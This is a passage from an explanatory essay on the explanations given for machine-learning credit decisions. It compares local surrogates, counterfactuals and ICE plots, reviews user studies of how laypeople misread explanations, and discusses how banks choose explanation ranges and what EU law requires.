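| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread (£10,000 for income, £4,000 for debt) | £43,300 | £8,000 |

All three rows lead to a score of 60. In one she clears her debt, in another she leaves it unchanged, and the bank's model gives no reason to prefer either. Infinitely many other combinations also reach 60. Some methods offer several counterfactuals, but somebody still has to decide which ones to show.

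Counterfactuals therefore also depend on what counts as near, but a poor choice does less harm than it does with a surrogate. A surrogate with a badly chosen width can make a false prediction about the applicant's score, whereas a counterfactual found with a badly chosen distance is still true, though it may be of no use to her.

A counterfactual is also true only while everything else about the applicant stays the same. Amgoud and Cooper prove that, for models with a finite number of possible inputs, no method can always give an answer that mentions only changed values and guarantees a different decision whatever the other features are. Suppose a bank lends to people who have either a guarantor or a mortgage, but not both. An applicant with neither could get a loan by finding a guarantor, but not if she also took out a mortgage. No set of changes guarantees her a loan regardless of her other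 features. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the change works for this applicant as she is now.

### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it reports | What the user must still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | A minimum precision | A rule and its coverage | The precision, the bins and how to draw variants |
| Certified trust regions | A minimum fidelity | The half-width of a cube | The fidelity measure, the threshold, the scaling of features and the query budget |
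| R-LOCO | Similar feature losses within a group | The average loss for each feature | The clustering method and the measure of loss |
| LINEX | Agreement on sign between neighbourhoods | Cautious coefficients | The neighbourhoods |
| Forward marginal effects | A change in the input | The change in output and the non-linearity measure | The step |
| Counterfactual explanations | The desired output | An input that produces it | The distance and which counterfactuals to show |

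An anchor cannot reverse when the settings change, because every anchor for an applicant predicts the decision she received. Two analysts might give a refused applicant different rules, but both rules would predict refusal. However, an anchor does not show her which way to change her features. Forward marginal effects and counterfactuals do give a direction, and it can change with the step or the target. But the applicant can see the step or target in the explanation itself, in pounds or points, whereas a list of LIME coefficients does not include the kernel width.

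## Which range suits a person affected by a decision

A bank usually chooses what its explanation to a refused applicant covers, and researchers disagree about what it should send her. Some would not give her a local surrogate. Others would fit the surrogate to her question, show her several ranges, or tell her where the surrogate stops working.

### Lines for experts, contrasts for laypeople

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics. Newton's laws fail at very large and very small scales, but this does little harm to the engineers who use them every day, because they know roughly where the failures begin. To trust such a model, a person has to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down, and where its behaviour is uncertain. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that a recipient who doesn't know these limits will at best not understand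 a local approximation and at worst be misled by it.

They object to giving a surrogate to someone who has no way of learning its limits, but they don't reject surrogates altogether. A developer who has tested the same surrogate over a known domain can use it to answer many "what if" questions, which makes it more informative than an explanation of a single decision.

The case for giving laypeople contrastive explanations, which say why one outcome occurred instead of another, relies on Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. According to the review, people usually ask why something happened instead of what they expected. They want one or two causes, not a complete list, and they often settle in conversation which causes matter. A counterfactual explanation suits this kind of question, and the software can compute it exactly.

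Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual is a single case, so a person can't draw any useful conclusion from it if the case has nothing to do with what she cares about. They add that a surrogate has the same problem if its neighbourhood contains no relevant cases.

### Three questions about one score

In the running example, changing a feature by $x$ changes the applicant's score by $x - 2\sin x$. The tangent at her present position has slope −1, while the wide line fitted at $\sigma = 5$ has slope +1, so the choice of range reverses the sign of the feature's estimated effect on her score.

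| Question | Answer from the tangent | Answer from the wide line | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the score change if $x$ rises by 0.5? | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.46 |
| What would raise the score by 2? | $x = -2$, which actually changes the score by −0.18 | $x = 2$, which actually changes it by +0.18 | The nearest answer is $x \approx 2.75$ |
| Does the model generally reward a higher $x$? | No | Yes | Yes |

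The tangent is nearly right about the small change, while the wide line has the wrong sign. For the general question, the wide line has the right sign and the tangent has the wrong one, because if two people differ only in this feature, and by more than 3.79, the one with the higher value always gets the higher score.

Neither line helps with the second question. Someone who followed the tangent would lower $x$, but no reduction in $x$ can raise this score by more than 0.68. Someone who followed the wide line would move $x$ in the right direction but get less than a tenth of the gain she expected.

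An intermediate range does better. At $\sigma = 2$ the slope is 0.73, so the line predicts that $x = 2.74$ is enough, and the true gain there is 1.96. This supports matching the range to the question. But an analyst would have trouble finding this range without first solving the problem directly, and choosing a range by goodness of fit would rule it out because the line's $R^2$ is only 0.55.

For a larger target, there may be no suitable width. To gain 5 points, the applicant needs to raise $x$ by 3.79, an average of 1.32 points per unit. The slope of the fitted line never exceeds 1 at any $\sigma$, so every upward-sloping line implies that she must raise $x$ by at least 5, about a third more than necessary. If $x$ were thousands of pounds of debt repaid, she would repay at least £1,200 more than she needed to.

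A counterfactual gives the correct change of 2.75, but it can do harm if she assumes that any step towards it will help. If she manages only half of that change, her score falls by 0.59. Someone who is likely to make only part of the change needs to know about this drop as well as the full change required.

For a single feature, the bank could show her the curve, which answers all three questions. Software can draw this curve, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, by varying one feature and holding the others fixed. The only range the bank has to choose is the length of the axis. This works well when she can change only one feature. With several features she gets several curves, and she can add up their effects only if the model is additive.

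### Grounds for a challenge

Someone who wants to contest a decision instead needs evidence that it was wrong or unfair. Suppose $x$ measures how reliably she has paid past bills, and a higher $x$ generally improves the model's result but worsens it for records close to hers. She then has good reason to ask the bank for an explanation.

She can see this only by comparing two ranges. If she gets only the tangent, she may think the bank penalises reliable payers in general, which is false and easy for the bank to refute. The wide line alone would not show her that anything was odd about her case. The reversal puts the burden of explanation on the bank, which a single coefficient would not do. It doesn't prove an error, though, since the model may reflect a real pattern among people with records like hers.

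This is the best argument for showing several ranges. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that analysts report where local and global surrogates disagree. They also ask analysts to report the region in which an explanation is valid, the kernel and sampling parameters, and the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit.

A kernel width of 2.37 would be of little use to an applicant. She needs the same information in the units of her own application, for example that the line holds for incomes between £28,000 and £32,000. In the running example, the tangent stays within 0.1 of the true score for changes of up to 0.67 in either direction. If the bank told her this, she could use the tangent for a change of 0.5 and would know not to trust it for one of −2, but she would still not know how to gain 2 points.

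Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a reason to doubt that one range could suit everyone. They adopt a distinction between completeness, how well someone's understanding holds in general, and soundness, how accurate it is about a particular case. Too much of either without the other leaves an explanation uninformative, and the right balance depends on the recipient. Roughly, a wide range favours completeness and a narrow one favours soundness. An applicant with one case at stake will probably want more soundness than a journalist writing about the bank, though the applicant also needs some completeness if she is planning a large change.

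### Do people notice where an explanation ends?

Much of this argument depends on how laypeople treat the limits of an explanation. If they recognise the limits without help, a narrow line is fairly safe. If they ignore the limits even when the bank states them, adding a range to the letter will achieve little.

*Nothing Else Matters*, which introduced an early version of Anchors, proposes measuring this by coverage, which is how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, and precision, which is how often their predictions are correct. A person with high coverage and low precision is applying the explanation where it doesn't hold. In a later study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people predicted a model's behaviour on unseen cases with less effort and higher precision when they had anchors than when they had linear explanations or none. This fits the idea that explicit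 conditions help people recognise where a rule applies.

*MaNtLE* (2023) is less encouraging. It introduced a method for generating plain-language explanations and tested it on models trained on the Adult census data. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after reading an explanation.

| Explanation | Cases in which predictions improved | Cases in which they got worse |
|---|---|---|
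| MaNtLE | 46% | 19% |
| Anchors | 19% | 31% |
| LIME | 15% | 38% |

LIME made people's predictions worse more than twice as often as it made them better, and Anchors also made them worse more often than better. The two results may be compatible, because people can be precise about the few cases a rule covers and still get no help with the rest, and the percentages in the table include cases that a rule may not have covered. *MaNtLE* was also testing its own method, which is a reason for some caution about its comparison with rivals. The poor result for LIME is harder to dismiss, because an explanation with no effect would not have made so many predictions worse.

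People may also fail to notice that they have misunderstood. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) observed non-technical users trying to infer a model's general behaviour from explanations of individual cases. Forty people in a moderated study and 107 crowd workers online used a spreadsheet-like interface with SHAP values. They became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it. Nobody examines the understanding of an applicant who reads a letter from a bank, so she may remain as confident as she was at first. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites similar evidence that novices benefit less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

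People can be most prone to misread the explanations they understand best. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people online four kinds of explanation: feature importance, a picture of the model's decision surface, a counterfactual, and a description of the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about what it conveyed and another about what it left open. They understood feature importance and the decision surface best, but also drew the most unsupported conclusions from these two. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised what the explanation left open.

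Counterfactuals were less misleading than linear explanations, which partly supports Mittelstadt and colleagues, but they were also harder to understand. The models in this study were simple and transparent, so the misreadings can't have come from a surrogate that matched its black box badly.

### What happens when people learn the limits

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell people what an explanation leaves out. The task resembled the bank example. A small neural network scored applications for a higher credit card limit using six features, and participants had to interpret explanations of individual scores.

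The study began with interviews of nine people with no training in machine learning. Four assumed that the sign and size of a feature's contribution showed how changing the feature would move the score. One reasoned that three features had counted against the applicant, so their values must be low and the applicant should increase them. The study used SHAP values, which don't support this inference. In the running example, a feature could be holding the score down even though raising the feature's value slightly would lower the score further.

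With counterfactuals, all nine understood what the applicant would have to change, but seven made another mistake by assuming that the features in the smallest change were the most important in the original decision.

The interviewers then showed all three types of explanation together on a dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. This did not reliably correct people's mistakes. Many relied on the explanation they found most intuitive, took any apparent agreement from the others as confirmation, and ignored what didn't fit. The explanations differed in type, not range, so this evidence is indirect. Still, an applicant who sees a narrow and a wide coefficient side by side, such as −1 and +1, may just pick the one that makes more sense to her.

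The main study had 316 valid online participants. One group received only an explanation and a brief note on what it conveyed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when an explanation could not answer their question and why. For a third group, the chatbot also provided an explanation that could answer it. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Six of the questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

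| Help received | Recognised the limit, feature importance | Recognised the limit, ICE plot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limit | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limit and gives a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The group in the third row did better at recognising what the *original* explanation could not tell them. Seeing the right tool for a question apparently helped people see why the other one was wrong. The two chatbot groups took about the same time, 15.7 and 16.2 minutes on average, so extra effort is unlikely to explain the difference between them. It may explain part of their advantage over the first group, though, who took 10.1 minutes and had no conversation.

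For feature importance, people became better at the questions that did have an answer, going from 67.6% correct to 79.2% with the limits stated and 80.4% with the additional explanation. They should have become worse at these questions if the chatbot had just taught them to answer "cannot tell" more often.

For banks, the low figures matter as much as the improvement. Even with a chatbot to explain the limits of feature importance, people missed those limits half of the time. A sentence in a letter would probably help less, since the reader would have nobody to question. About 77.5% of the questions that participants chose to ask went beyond what the displayed explanation could answer. Among people who saw feature importance, the most common of these questions were about what to change. Software classified the questions, so the figures are approximate, but they suggest that stating a range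 will often leave an applicant without the answer she wanted.

None of these studies varied the range. They compared different kinds of explanation, or the same explanation with different amounts of help. They show that laypeople often conclude more than an explanation supports, but not whether people do better when the explanation covers a narrow range, covers a wide one, or states the range in pounds next to the coefficient.

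### The bank chooses the range

The argument so far has assumed that the bank wants to help. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this assumption is wrong for a refused loan. They contrast cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging her own model, with adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A bank that expects a complaint has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to challenge.

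According to Bordt and colleagues, a bank can choose the explanation method, its parameters (including LIME's bandwidth), the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the dataset that some methods use for comparison. They accept that researchers have found principled ways to set the bandwidth, but that leaves the other choices open. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet the SHAP values for the same case could differ even where the predictions agreed. A bank could therefore change its explanations by switching to an equally accurate model.

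The bank can choose a flattering range without lying. In the running example, the wide line accurately summarises the wide neighbourhood, and "a higher $x$ raises your score" sounds like sensible policy. But the applicant who follows it and raises $x$ by 0.5 loses 0.46 points. If she complains, the bank can say that it described the general pattern. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry about a similar problem, in which a provider offers a reasonable-sounding explanation to discourage someone from questioning the decision.

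*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of visualising explanations, including those of LIME, SHAP and Anchors, and reports that when the underlying model was biased, trust was lower where comprehension was higher. If understanding the explanation makes people trust a biased model less, a provider who wants their trust may benefit from leaving the explanation unclear.

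Counterfactuals don't remove the bank's discretion either. With a common black-box model on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual. A bank could send the one that is easiest to defend, such as one that requires a change the applicant will never manage to make. But because a counterfactual is a claim about a specific application, she can test it in a way that she can't test a coefficient without a stated range. If she meets the conditions and the same model still refuses her, the bank was wrong.

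Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and query the model directly, since that access makes the explanations redundant. This is convincing for a regulator, who could find the reversal in the running example by trying a few values of $x$, without fitting any line. It is less helpful to the applicant, who usually can't query the model and may only want to know what to do next. A regulator's finding that the model is lawful does not help her decide whether to pay off her debt or look for a better job.

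Letting the applicant choose could reduce the conflict. If the bank had to answer questions like "what would my score be if…?", she would set the step herself, and the bank would have no range to pick. Banks might object that many such answers would reveal the model to competitors or help people game it. Limiting the number of questions would reduce both risks. Three would have been enough to show her the dip and the recovery, if she had asked about the right values.

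### What European law asks for

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and about their significance and likely consequences. Article 22 gives people the right to contest such decisions. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation", but recitals, unlike articles, are not binding.

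In 2022, Bordt and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contains no general right to an explanation and that the meaning of the relevant provisions was unsettled. They expected that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to decide the matter. Official guidance asked for "simple ways" to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and did not necessarily require the full algorithm.

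The Court ruled on Article 15(1)(h) in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

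The Court's suggestion about varying the data is much closer to a forward marginal effect or a counterfactual than to a list of coefficients, but the Court did not specify how large the variation should be. For the applicant in the running example, a variation of 0.5 lowers the score and one of 2.75 raises it by 2 points, so a company could choose either and appear to comply. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" may be a stronger protection. A surrogate approximates the procedure, and one with the wrong sign for the change the person asked about would be hard to defend. No court seems to have tested that argument.

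Article 86 of the EU's final AI Act gives a separate right to people who are significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The draft Act that Bordt and colleagues analysed placed its transparency duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, and gave individuals no comparable right.

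Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the delay may not cover it.

None of these provisions mentions the range over which an explanation has to hold, so they give a bank no width, step size or minimum coverage to meet. A court could still read "meaningful" as requiring such a range, because a coefficient is not very meaningful if the recipient can't safely apply it to any particular change.

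### An experiment that could decide between the positions

A fairly simple experiment could supply the missing evidence. Researchers would give laypeople the same score and decision, and vary only what the explanation covers. One group would get a narrow line, a second a wide line, and a third both lines. A fourth would get the narrow line with its limits stated in everyday units. A fifth would get a direct answer to one question, such as what change would gain 2 points, and a sixth would see the whole curve.

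Every participant would then answer all three questions from the running example, with "cannot tell" as an option. Researchers would compare the answers with the model's real outputs and record how confident participants were in them. It would also help to let participants change $x$ and pay them according to the score they reach, because an applicant who makes the wrong change may lose a loan, and a questionnaire alone has no similar consequence.

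Half of the participants should see a model whose score always rises with $x$. Without that comparison, people might learn to expect a reversal, and researchers could not tell whether a warning about limits also discourages people from using a line that works well.

If each person answered one question, about 170 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% correct. Six groups would need about 1,000 people for each model. Asking each person several questions would reduce that number.

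The most informative comparison would test people on questions that the explanation was not designed to answer. If people who know the limits of the narrow line stop using it outside those limits, the objection of Mittelstadt and colleagues applies only to unlabelled lines, and banks could meet it by stating the limits in their letters. If people extrapolate anyway, as many participants did in the chatbot study, labels are not enough. People who learn that raising $x$ by 2.75 would help may also assume that raising it by 0.5 would help a little. If so, contrastive explanations can mislead in the same way, and the bank would also need to explain what smaller changes would do.
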